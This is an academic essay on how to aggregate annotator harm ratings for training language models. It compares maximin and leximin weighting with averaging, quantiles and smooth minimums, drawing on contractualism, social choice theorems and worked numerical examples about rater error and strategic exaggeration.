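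Developers would also have to decide which complaints count. Scanlon asks which general principles people could reasonably reject, so the relevant objection is one that anybody in the same position would have. On that standard, a rater who dislikes a reply because it treats a minority with respect has no complaint that counts, and neither, perhaps, does a rater with an unusually strong aversion to informal language. This filter makes the rule more defensible, but someone has to apply it. In *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003), Derek Parfit discusses the worry that the word "reasonably" makes Scanlon's formula empty, because people who already think an act is wrong will also think that its victims can reasonably reject any principle that allows it. Similarly, a developer might come to treat an objection as reasonable only if they share it.

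Contractualists also disagree about whether the strength of a complaint depends only on how much someone loses. Nagel gives greater urgency to the claims of people who are worse off, and Parfit argues that Scanlon should do something similar. In the running example, giving the worse off this extra weight could change the decision back to B, but only if a point at the bottom of the scale counted more than twice as much as a point near the top.

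Parfit also thinks Scanlon should stop refusing to add complaints together. Suppose one reply leaves a single rater 2 points worse off, and the alternative leaves each of a thousand raters 1.9 points worse off. If only the strongest complaint matters, the single rater prevails. On Parfit's view, the thousand raters' combined complaints could outweigh the single rater's.

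## The argument for using it on harm judgments

Contractualism may explain why one strong objection should outweigh many weak ones, but not why this should hold for ratings of harm in particular. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a separate argument for that, and it does not depend on Rawls. It takes them only a few sentences. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An annotator who rates a reply as harmful is judging it against a standard, not reporting how it affects their own welfare.
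2. Most annotators may fail to notice a harm that they do not suffer.
3. If so, a model trained on equally weighted judgments will learn to cause that harm.
4. Developers should combine judgments in whatever way best serves their social goals.
5. So for harm, it may be better to give some annotators' judgments more weight than others'.

Their examples of harms that a majority might miss are sexually demeaning images, rhetoric that excludes transgender people, and antisemitic tropes. The argument is reasonable, but its conclusion is only that some judgments should count for more. Giving all the weight to the person who objects most needs further support, and for this step Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer citations instead of an argument.

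None of the three works they cite is about harm ratings. Leben's algorithm takes no ratings from people. Bakker and colleagues trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept, and their participants rated how much they agreed with those statements. Weidinger and colleagues studied which principle people choose for an AI assistant behind a veil of ignorance, and the results are evidence about what people find fair. All three are precedents for protecting whoever is worst off, but they don't show whether the strictest rater on a panel is likely to be right about harm.

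### What a harm rating reports

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think discussions of aggregation often confuse different kinds of preference. A welfare preference is about what would be better for the person who has it. An all-things-considered preference also reflects moral and social reasons. An elicited preference is whatever answer a training method collects. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting their answers equally is a sensible way to estimate enjoyment, but a poor way to decide whether the model should write them.

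The distinction between welfare preferences and harm judgments matters because the usual theoretical case for adding up preferences is about welfare. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if the preferences of a group and all its members obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Equal weights follow from his veil-of-ignorance argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences. A harm rating is a judgment about whether a reply meets a standard, and there is no general reason to weight such judgments equally, just as a hospital would not give a receptionist's reading of an X-ray the same weight as a radiologist's.

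But the same premise further weakens the appeal to Rawls. If raters are judging the reply, the person who gives the lowest score need not be the worst off. Maximin weighting is then a precaution against overlooking harm, and it needs a different defense than a principle about fair shares does.

Whether the premise is true of a given dataset depends on what the developer asked annotators. Coyne contrasts instructions that call on an annotator's knowledge ("Is this harmful given what you know?") with instructions that ask the annotator to decide what the system should be able to produce. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne expects vague instructions like these to produce a mixture of answers to different questions.

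A low score can therefore mean several things, and maximin gives it the same weight whatever it means. For some questions, this is absurd. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each of two answers. The lowest estimate is a prediction about other people, not an objection, so maximin would defer to whichever annotator expected the fewest people to prefer the answer.

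### Who is at risk and who knows best

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for favouring the people a harm would affect. The moral reason is that these people have a stronger claim to protection. The epistemic reason is that they tend to be better informed about the harm. The paper treats these as alternative justifications for the same policy, but the two reasons can justify favouring different people.

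Suppose a chatbot gives a user a plan for eating very little, and three people rate it. A person recovering from anorexia rates it highly because it is what they want to hear. A doctor who treats eating disorders considers it dangerous. The third rater has no experience of eating disorders but finds all talk of dieting offensive, and gives the lowest score. The moral reason favours protecting the person in recovery, and the epistemic reason favours listening to the doctor, but maximin weighting follows the third rater. Here it reaches the right result by chance, but it would also follow that rater in rejecting a sensible answer about managing diabetes.

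The example also shows that moral priority belongs to people's interests, not necessarily their opinions. Protecting the person in recovery means overruling their rating. As with the student who has never heard of the Pell Grant, a person's score may not reflect how a reply will affect them.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of the epistemic reason. It draws on standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy which holds that people who have faced a form of oppression, and thought about it together, often develop concepts and habits of attention that others lack. For example, a Black woman in the United States may recognise that "Strong Black Woman" can be a harmful stereotype where other annotators see a compliment. If such annotators are a minority, a majority vote throws away the judgments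 of the people best placed to see the harm.

Their argument also applies to more ordinary expertise. They describe an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Nobody else on the panel notices it, so a vote makes her look like an outlier.

However, Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not all minority positions merit preservation, and they do not conclude that developers should defer to whoever dissents. People achieve a standpoint through shared reflection, so belonging to a marginalised group doesn't guarantee one, and outsiders can acquire it. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups instead of just recruiting more annotators from a demographic category.

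Better knowledge also seems to justify less than total deference. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* considers only the epistemic grounds for seeking out evidence from oppressed people, and leaves open whether moral reasons could justify "something closer to full deference". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that equal weighting may amount to epistemic injustice, that is, wronging people by giving too little credit to what they know. But correcting that injustice only requires giving their knowledge due credit, which could mean giving their judgments much less than all the weight.

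A lone objector also cannot easily claim a right to decide. Coyne distinguishes annotators who provide evidence from annotators who have authority, meaning that their decision binds the developer whether or not it is correct. Coyne argues that annotators could gain such authority as a random or representative group whose decisions the developer agrees to accept. A single annotator does not have it just by being an annotator. The best case for maximin weighting of harm judgments is therefore that the strongest objection is good evidence, or at least evidence that is dangerous to ignore.

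### Why a utilitarian might accept the rule

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the procedure a developer follows from the standard that makes its results right or wrong. A utilitarian, for example, thinks the right outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, but may still think people will do worse by trying to calculate total welfare at every step than by following a simpler rule. Many airlines let either pilot call off a landing, and the other must comply. This policy makes sense even if the more worried pilot is sometimes wrong, because an unnecessary second approach uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while a missed hazard can kill everyone on board.

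The same reasoning could support maximin weighting. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 replies contain a harm that is hard to spot. Five raters judge each reply independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of flagging a harmful reply and a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless one. The developer can block a reply when at least three raters flag it or when any rater does. If raters can only answer yes or no, the second rule is equivalent to following the strongest objector.

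| Blocking rule | Harmful replies let through | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Majority flags it | 84 | 1 |
| Anyone flags it | 17 | 204 |

Following the objector blocks 67 more harmful replies but also 203 more harmless ones. A utilitarian should therefore follow the objector if letting through a harmful reply is more than about three times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is plausible for replies that could lead to a death, but not for replies that are a little rude.

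The example also shows when majority voting fails. Coyne notes that majority voting on factual questions is usually defended with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. When most annotators don't notice a harm, each is more likely to be wrong, and the majority of a larger group is more likely to miss it. The numbers above are invented, though, and they are based on the assumption that raters miss harms independently, which favors maximin weighting. If all five raters share a blind spot, no one objects and neither rule detects the harm.

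Separating procedure from standard lets a developer try the proposal without settling any dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. It also makes the proposal easier to reject, because a prioritarian would have as much reason as a utilitarian to drop a rule that blocks many useful replies and prevents little harm.

### Milder ways to protect the people affected

The same passage suggests choosing the annotators whom a harm would most directly affect. This fits the moral and epistemic reasons better than maximin weighting, because both are reasons to listen to affected people and neither depends on how strongly anyone objects. It also allows those people to disagree with one another. Coyne points out that recruiting a panel for its knowledge of different kinds of harm and then losing that knowledge by averaging would be self-defeating, so a developer who selects affected annotators must still choose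 an aggregation rule carefully.

Another option is to keep everyone on the panel but weight their scores unequally. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) defines a message's toxicity for a group as a weighted mean of its toxicity for each part of the audience. The weights add up to 1 and can be larger for people who are vulnerable or targeted by the message. Maximin is the limiting case in which one person has all the weight, except that it chooses that person after seeing the scores. In the running example, an objector targeted by the message could have half the weight and reply A would still win, because B wins only if the objector has more than two thirds.

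Unlike maximin weighting, the veto for copyright holders also sets limits in advance on who may object and to what. A copyright holder could block a copy of their novel but not a recipe they found distasteful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two justifications for the veto, and these limits apply under both. Scanlon's contractualism might require it, because respecting people means taking their claims of ownership seriously, or everyone might prefer it on reflection, once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

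Maximin weighting does have one advantage over all these alternatives. It responds to strong objections from any evaluator, so it can catch harms that the developer did not foresee. A developer must already know whom a reply might harm in order to select affected annotators, weight them more heavily or give them a veto. The evaluator who noticed the privacy risk belonged to no group that anyone would have thought to recruit. However, a developer could get much of the same benefit by treating a strong objection as a reason to investigate.

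### When the objector is not the person harmed

The argument assumes that majorities are too lenient about harms to other people, but they can also be too strict. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people in the United States rate posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. Half the ratings of each post came from members of the group and half from outsiders, and everyone judged whether the post would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts, and in those cases outsiders called the post toxic more often than members did. Outsiders were stricter than members about posts on Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but more lenient about posts on Asian people.

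These results suggest that a rule based on the harshest score would often follow an outsider's judgment, although they compare groups of raters and don't show who gave each post its harshest score. A model trained this way to protect a group might learn to suppress reclaimed slurs and other language that its members use among themselves.

A defender could reply that insiders are not always right either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper that people's preferences adapt to oppressive circumstances, so someone who hears an insult every day may stop rating it as harmful. Strict raters may also be better raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, in one dataset, the annotators with the most consistent harm judgments rated content as more harmful. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), people with more experience of online toxicity also tend to give higher harm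 ratings.

This is weak support for maximin weighting. A rater who gives everything the worst score is consistent, and a tendency among strict raters as a group does not make the strictest of them right about a particular reply. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability harms in language models, gives some idea of how often an objector might be wrong. When two annotators disagreed about whether a reply was harmful, another rater decided, and judged 57 of the disputed cases harmful and 86 safe. Always siding with the objector would have contradicted that rater in 60 percent of these cases.

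The better reply is to ask objectors for their reasons, as Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend for disagreements in general. An objection can then count for less if it rests on a mistake and for more if it points to an overlooked danger. This would have given weight to the evaluator's privacy concern. But the rule would no longer be maximin weighting, because how much an objection counts would depend on the quality of the reason behind it.

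### When someone objects to a refusal

Annotators who rate the harmfulness of replies are usually not asked to rate the harm of not replying. If a refusal counts as harmless by default, maximin weighting will favour it whenever anyone objects strongly to an answer, even though a refusal can hurt people who needed the information.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to test street drugs for fentanyl, an opioid that causes many overdoses. Five raters score a helpful answer 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 for acceptability, and the fifth gives it a 2 because they think it encourages drug use. If nobody rates a refusal, that 2 looks like a strong reason to refuse. Suppose the same raters, in the same order, score a refusal 1, 5, 5, 6 and 9, and the first gives it a 1 because they lost a brother to an overdose. The answer wins on the level reading, since its lowest score is 2 and the refusal's is 1. It also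 wins on the complaint reading, since the fifth rater would lose 7 points from the answer and the first would lose 8 from the refusal. A veto on any response scored 2 or lower would rule out both options.

Maximin has no built-in bias toward refusal, as long as refusal is one of the options people rate. A developer could ask raters what harm might follow from replying and from refusing. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) used similar questions in an audit of the filters that remove text from training data. Two linguistics students decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences, and could describe the harm that might follow from keeping it and from removing it. They still disagreed on 15 percent of the sentences, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.46.

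This answer works only if someone on the panel can speak for the people who need the reply. It is also weaker on political questions, where the main concern may be who is entitled to decide. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The question has a correct answer, but Coyne thinks refusing raises an issue of democratic legitimacy, and recommends input from a representative group. Maximin weighting would give the decision to one member of that group.

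### When one person's offence outweighs many people's need

Suppose a teenager asks how contraception works. One rater finds an accurate answer disgusting, while four others think it is exactly what the teenager needs. Under the level reading, the one rater can block the answer for everyone who asks.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply in two ways. First, if the rater was asked to judge harm, then disgust answers the wrong question, and clearer instructions might remove it from the data. Second, in their example of competing preferences, one person would rather not wear a mask and another would become severely ill as a result, and the preference against severe illness should count for more. By the same standard, an unwanted pregnancy counts for more than a moment of disgust, so the strongest objection is to withholding the answer, and a rule that gives that objection all the weight favours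 the teenager.

This is a good reply, but it measures the strength of an objection by what people stand to lose, not by how low a score they give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such comparisons need a moral justification, which ratings can't supply. Even with that justification, the rule would ignore how many people need the answer, which is Parfit's objection to Scanlon.

Their broader position suggests using the rule less often. They argue that when an AI system has little effect on anyone but its users, little is lost if people who disagree use different systems. The rater who dislikes frank answers about sex could have a chatbot that avoids them, and the teenager could have one that doesn't. That leaves the rule for cases where a reply to one person endangers another, such as instructions for stalking someone, and refusing in those cases denies the user little that they had any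 right to.

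## What the mathematics shows

A developer who wants to protect people from dangerous replies does not have to choose between counting everyone equally and counting only the strongest objector. Both options belong to one family of welfare functions, the formulas that turn individual scores into a group score:

W_α = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is rater i's score, n is the number of raters, and α sets how much extra influence low scores have. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, which ranks options as the Nash product does. As α grows without limit, W_α approaches the lowest score. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, writes the same family with p = 1 − α and places prioritarian rules between the mean and the lowest score.

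In the running example, five raters give reply A scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, and reply B scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 3.

| α | Reply A | Reply B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 6.80 | 5.40 | A |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 6.06 | 5.22 | A |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Tie |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.74 | B |
| 10 | 2.39 | 3.58 | B |
| No limit (minimum) | 2 | 3 | B |

A leads at every value of α below 2, and B leads at every value above 2. Under A, a small gain for the objector counts (8/2)^α times as much as the same gain for one of the other raters, which is 4 times as much at α = 1 and 16 times as much at α = 2. A developer can therefore give a small gain for the objector almost 16 times the weight of the same gain for another rater and still choose A.

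If α is 1 or more, a single zero reduces the group score to zero, however much everyone else likes the reply. Scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0 therefore tie with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Even the Nash product, which is usually a moderate rule, gives every rater a veto if the scale starts at 0.

Cousins also uses a game to describe milder rules. A "Dæmon" builds a world, and an "Angel" then decides which of its inhabitants the Dæmon will become. If the Angel can always pick the worst-off inhabitant, the Dæmon has to maximise the minimum. Limiting the Angel's power produces the milder rules. For example, if the Angel chooses only half the time and chance decides otherwise, the Dæmon should maximise the average of the minimum and the mean. Under that rule, A scores 4.4 and B scores 4.2, and B wins only when the minimum has more than 58 percent of the weight. Another group of rules sorts the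 scores and applies fixed weights, with larger weights for lower scores. Buchak's squared weights, for example, give 36 percent to the lowest of five scores.

### The conditions that single out leximin

The minimum alone is a crude rule because it ignores everyone above the bottom. It treats scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2 as no better than five scores of 2. Leximin avoids this by using the higher scores to break ties. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that it is the only rule for ranking options that meets four conditions:

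- Anonymity: it makes no difference which rater gave which scores.
- Strong Pareto: if every rater scores one reply at least as high as another, and somebody scores it higher, it ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two replies depends only on the scores of those two.
- Hammond equity: if two replies differ for only two raters, who disagree about them, and one of these raters is worse off than the other under both replies, that rater's preference decides.

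The last condition, named after the economist Peter Hammond, is the main reason one person can prevail over any number. It covers only conflicts between two people, but it can be applied repeatedly. Suppose that, starting from A, the first rater loses 2 points and the objector gains a quarter of a point. The scores become 6, 8, 8, 8 and 2.25, which is an improvement under Hammond equity. Repeating this with the second, third and fourth raters produces 6, 6, 6, 6 and 3, which is B. Each step is an improvement, so B must be better than A. The same argument works for a thousand satisfied raters, with a thousand smaller steps.

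d’Aspremont and Gevers call this kind of equity extremist, and they describe leximin as a dictatorship of a rank. The dictator is whoever occupies the lowest position at which the two options differ, so it can be a different person each time. Cousins expresses the same extremism in terms of efficiency. Under the minimum, taking utility from someone better off to help someone worse off is worthwhile no matter how much of it disappears on the way.

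Hammond equity does not require that anyone benefit overall from more equality. *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* shows that, when the principle alone is used to measure inequality, one distribution is less unequal than another if it ranks higher under both leximin and a rule that favors keeping the highest scores low. Leximin remains as the sole rule only with the further condition that a gain for anyone is an improvement.

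A supporter of maximin weighting therefore has to defend Hammond equity for ratings, which is hard without knowing what the ratings measure. The other conditions are less controversial, although anonymity rules out some of the milder proposals for harm ratings, namely those that give extra weight to the people a message targets.

The complaint reading also fails the independence condition. With only A and B available, the largest complaint is 1 point against A and 2 against B, so A wins. Now add reply D, which the first four raters score 1 and the fifth scores 7. The fifth rater's best option is now D, which raises their complaint to 5 against A and 4 against B. The largest complaint against D is 7, so B now has the smallest maximum complaint and wins, although no rater has changed their scores for A or B. This matters for a language model because the alternatives depend on which replies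 the developer happened to generate.

### What ratings must have in common

All these calculations assume that one rater's 3 can be meaningfully compared with another rater's 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison between people. A level comparison is about who is better off, a unit comparison is about who gains or loses more, and a zero comparison is about who is above or below some fixed point.

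One can test which comparisons a rule needs by changing the scores while preserving the information they are supposed to carry. Suppose only the order of the scores across all raters matters. A developer could then relabel 2 as 1, 3 as 4 and 6 as 7, and leave 8 alone. A's scores become 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1, and B's become 7, 7, 7, 7 and 4. The level reading still chooses B, which has the higher minimum. But the complaint reading switches from A to B, because the fifth rater now loses 3 points under A while the others each lose only 1 under B.

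Suppose instead that differences are comparable but levels are not, perhaps because the fifth rater is a harsh marker. Adding 5 to both of that rater's scores raises them to 7 for A and 8 for B. The complaints are still 1 against A and 2 against B, so the complaint reading selects A as before. But A's lowest score is now 7 and B's is 6, so the level reading switches from B to A.

| Rule | What the ratings must share |
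|---|---|
| Lowest score (level) | Levels: one person's 3 is worse than another's 4 |
| Largest loss (complaint) | Differences: a one-point loss is equally large for everyone |
| Mean | Differences |
| Veto | A cut-off that means the same for everyone |
| Nash product | A meaningful zero for each person |
| Other values of α between the mean and the minimum | Levels, differences and a meaningful zero |

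Because α needs a scale with a meaningful zero, a developer who picks α without considering the scale has not decided how much priority the objector should have. If the rating form ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, every score would rise by 1. At α = 2, A would then get 6.43 and B 6.09, so A would win where the two had tied.

The choice between the mean and the minimum can even depend on which comparisons between raters' scores are meaningful. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that utilitarianism follows from anonymity, strong Pareto and independence when only differences are comparable. When only levels are comparable, the same conditions lead to leximin, provided the rule also ignores people who are indifferent between all the options and does not always side with the best-off person who has a preference. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that anyone who can compare people at all will probably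 be able to compare both levels and differences, so leximin should not be chosen just because levels seem easier to compare. When both are comparable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, similar conditions leave only leximin and rules that follow the sum except perhaps in ties.

A common unit would make differences in utility comparable across raters, but not levels. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) count utilities as comparable when they share a unit of measurement, much as prices in the same currency do. They prove that choosing a suitable unit fixes each person's utility only up to an additive constant, so adding 5 to all of one rater's scores would still be consistent with that unit. If a developer could find such a unit for harm, it would support the complaint reading, but the level reading would also need a way to line up the raters'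 starting points.

### Why pairwise choices are not enough

Most reward models learn from comparisons, which supply neither levels nor differences directly, since a strong preference and a weak one count the same.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the missing information matters. One reply gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the Nash product and the minimum both favour the first reply. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two replies can produce the same data as one split between strong opposing preferences, because each reply wins half the time in both cases.

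Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the types of rater in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. It can also help to ask people to choose the best of three replies, or to record how long they take to answer, because response times may indicate how strong a preference is.

Collecting more comparisons does not reveal utility levels. In the standard model, the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between their utilities. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities does not change that person's choice probabilities, so no amount of comparison data can show who is worst off. Differences in utility can be recovered only if everyone's choices are equally noisy. Otherwise, a careful rater with mild preferences looks the same as a careless rater with strong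 ones. A developer who wants to apply maximin to utility levels has to ask for ratings and then make them comparable across people.

However, ordinary reward learning does not always disadvantage minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it ranks replies by Borda count, which tends to favour compromises when there are several replies. Suppose three raters rank reply E first, F second and G third, while two rank F first, G second and E third. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, F scores 7 and E scores 6, even though a majority prefers E to F. F is also the only reply that nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues note that taking a majority vote on each pair before training removes this effect, because the model then ranks replies by how many pairwise contests they win.

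Their survey also covers Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that solves a different kind of maximin problem. It searches for the model whose replies do best against its toughest rival, as judged by the population's preferences. The minimum is over rival models instead of people, so with only A and B to choose from, the method selects A because four of five raters prefer it.

### When higher ratings lower the score

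Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving all the weight to the strongest objector only when disagreement is significant. Suppose a developer implements this by scoring a reply at its mean rating when the ratings span at most 4 points, and at its minimum rating otherwise. Ratings of 4, 4 and 8 span 4 points, so the reply scores 5.33. If the third rater raises the 8 to a 9, the span becomes 5 and the score falls to 4. Training now discourages the reply, even though no rater likes it less. A rival reply that everyone rates 5 would lose to it before the change but beat it afterward.

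This violates the Pareto condition and gives the third rater a reason to hide their enthusiasm. The damage could be considerable after fine-tuning because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in what a model produces.

A gradual switch does not solve the problem. Suppose the rule moves smoothly from the mean to the minimum as the span grows. If two ratings are 4 and the third is slightly higher, the score is above 4 because the mean still has some weight. Once the third rating is high enough for the minimum to have all the weight, the score is exactly 4. Somewhere in between, raising the third rating must lower the score.

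Applying one rule to the whole prompt does not help either if the ratings determine which rule applies. When the rating of 9 triggers the switch, the developer compares all the replies by their lowest ratings, and the improved reply still loses to the one that everyone rates 5.

Two other designs avoid the problem. A developer can fix the weights on the mean and the minimum before seeing the ratings. With equal weights, ratings of 4, 4 and 8 give a score of 4.67, and ratings of 4, 4 and 9 give 4.83. A developer can also choose the rule by topic before anyone rates the replies, for instance by using the minimum for instructions that could injure someone and the mean for questions of tone. That would still reserve maximin weighting for special cases, but those cases would be dangerous topics rather than disagreements.

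### Larger panels and false objections

Adding raters normally makes a collective judgment more reliable, but with maximin weighting it also creates more chances for a mistake to decide the outcome. If each rater wrongly objects to a harmless reply 5 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n raters wrongly objects is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 23 percent with 5 raters, 64 percent with 20 and 99 percent with 100. Keeping the figure at 23 percent with 100 raters would require each to wrongly object to only about one in 390 harmless replies.

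The lowest numerical rating also tends to fall as more raters are added, for the same reason. Suppose every rater would give a reply 7 on reflection, but their actual scores vary around 7 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score will average about 5.8 with 5 raters, 5.1 with 20 and 4.5 with 100. If replies are ranked by their lowest score, one that deserves a 6 and has 5 raters will usually rank above one that deserves a 7 and has 100. A developer using the minimum should therefore give every reply the same number of raters, or at least correct for the difference.

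Larger panels do catch more real harms. The following table adds the earlier assumption that each rater independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing a harmful reply.

| Raters | Objections needed to block | Harmful replies blocked | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 23% |
| 20 | 1 | 99.9% | 64% |
| 100 | 1 | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| 20 | 3 | 96% | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 3% |

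Requiring three objections from a panel of 20 does better on both counts than requiring one from a panel of 5. The equivalent for numerical ratings is a low quantile, such as the third-lowest of 20 scores, instead of the minimum. This looks like a cheap improvement for a developer who can afford more raters.

The improvement holds only if several raters can notice the same harm. If only one rater in 20 has the relevant experience, as with the evaluator who spotted a privacy risk, the third-lowest score will not reflect what that person knows. A low quantile protects a sizeable minority but loses the protection for a lone objector that distinguishes maximin weighting from its rivals. A developer could keep some of that protection by sending any lone objection to a second panel.

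Real mistakes may also be less independent than assumed in the table. If an ambiguous instruction misleads many raters at once, requiring several objections will filter out few of those errors.

### How exaggeration pays

Raters who care about the outcome may also deliberately score a reply lower than they think it deserves. In the running example, the level reading selects B, although four of the five raters prefer A. Any one of the four can make A win by scoring B as 1 instead of 6, because B's lowest score is then 1 and A's is 2. The fifth rater can respond by scoring A as 0, and one of the four can then score B as 0, which leaves the two replies tied with a lowest score of 0.

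If everyone then gives 10 to their favourite and 0 to the other reply, leximin breaks the tie in favour of the reply with fewer zeros. A has one zero and B has four, so A wins. When everyone exaggerates like this, leximin picks the reply that most people prefer, even though it was designed to protect minorities.

*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies maximin for groups that must accept or reject each of a list of related statements. It measures a member's dissatisfaction by the number of group answers that differ from their own. The maximin condition requires a collective judgment that makes the most dissatisfied member's dissatisfaction as low as possible. The equity condition instead requires the smallest possible gap between the most and least dissatisfied members.

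These two ideas of fairness conflict. Write acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, and suppose one person's answers to six questions are 110000 and another's are 001100. The group could adopt 010000, which differs from the first person's answers on one question and from the second's on three, or 111111, which differs from each person's answers on four. Its only other options are the two people's own sets of answers. Maximin chooses 010000 because its largest distance is only 3. Equity chooses 111111 because both people are equally dissatisfied, even though both are worse off than under 010000. Botan and colleagues study a rule for each condition: MaxHam, which minimises the largest distance, and MaxEq, which minimises the largest gap between any two people's distances. A rule that always follows the majority violates both conditions.

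They prove that a rule satisfying either condition must sometimes reward lying. For example, one of their sets of possible outcomes could represent six restrictions on a model, which the developer can adopt only in packages: none, the first two, the first three or all six. If one person wants the first three, another wants none and both are honest, MaxHam adopts the first two, which is one restriction away from the first person's view and two away from the second's. If the first person instead claims to want all six, MaxHam adopts the first three, which is what that person wanted. MaxEq gives the same results.

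Maximin does better against cruder tactics. Botan and colleagues prove that under their maximin condition nobody gains by refusing to take part or by reporting the opposite of their view on every question. Staying away removes a person's dissatisfaction from the calculation, so the outcome is less likely to move towards their view. Reversing their answers pulls the outcome away from what they want. The equity condition offers neither protection. This advantage is modest because someone who wants to influence a panel is more likely to overstate their real view than to reverse it.

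Labelers can manipulate averages too. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises the sum of everyone's utility is strategyproof. Their example for the sum has two labelers and two features of a reply, which might be detail and caution. The first labeler values only detail and the second only caution. A balanced reply offers 0.5 of each, and a detailed reply offers 0.75 of detail and no caution. The balanced reply wins with a total utility of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the detailed reply wins.

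Exaggeration also works if the developer picks the reply with the higher minimum, but the first labeler then has to pretend to dislike caution more than they like detail. So exaggeration alone is not a decisive objection to maximin. Maximin differs from averaging in how little one person's influence shrinks as the panel grows. On a panel of 100, changing one score from 10 to 0 lowers the mean by 0.1 but lowers the minimum to 0.

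These results show what raters could gain by lying, not how often they lie. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) assumes that labelers are selfish and may misreport to steer the system towards their own preferences. This assumption seems more plausible for activists who volunteer to rate political replies than for contractors who will never use the model.

### Remedies for error and exaggeration

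Some rules are much harder to manipulate, but they tend to achieve this by no longer giving priority to the strongest objector. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking a median of the preferences that the system infers from each labeler's choices. Under certain assumptions, labelers can gain very little by lying, and the result approaches the highest average welfare as the number of labelers and the amount of data grow. In the running example, the median score is 8 for A and 6 for B whatever the fifth rater reports, so neither a false objection nor an honest one from that rater changes the result.

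Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without such assumptions, ensuring that labelers never gain by lying can in the worst case reduce average welfare to 1/k of the best achievable, where k is the number of labelers. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. A rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options, and either can turn out badly for almost everyone.

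A smooth minimum addresses a different problem. It replaces the lowest score with

S_β = −(1/β) ln[(1/n) Σ e^(−βu_i)],

which is close to the mean when β is small and close to the minimum when β is large. Applied to the size of objections instead of scores, the same idea gives a smooth maximum. In the running example, B overtakes A when β passes about 0.47. Unlike W_α, this rule gives the same ranking if every score rises by a point, so it does not depend on where the scale starts. It also always rewards a higher rating, which avoids the trigger problem. But it reduces the effect of a false objection only by moving towards the mean. At β = 1, four scores of 8 and one of 0 produce a score of just 1.6.

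Using groups instead of individuals protects better against both error and exaggeration, because averaging within a group dilutes any single rating. If 100 raters score the reply that deserves a 7, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest individual score averages about 4.5. If the developer divides the raters into five groups of 20, the lowest group average is usually about 6.7. One rater can move their group's average by at most half a point on a ten-point scale. This helps explain the appeal of group-based training methods such as MaxMin-RLHF. The drawback, as before, is that the objector's influence depends on how the developer draws the groups.

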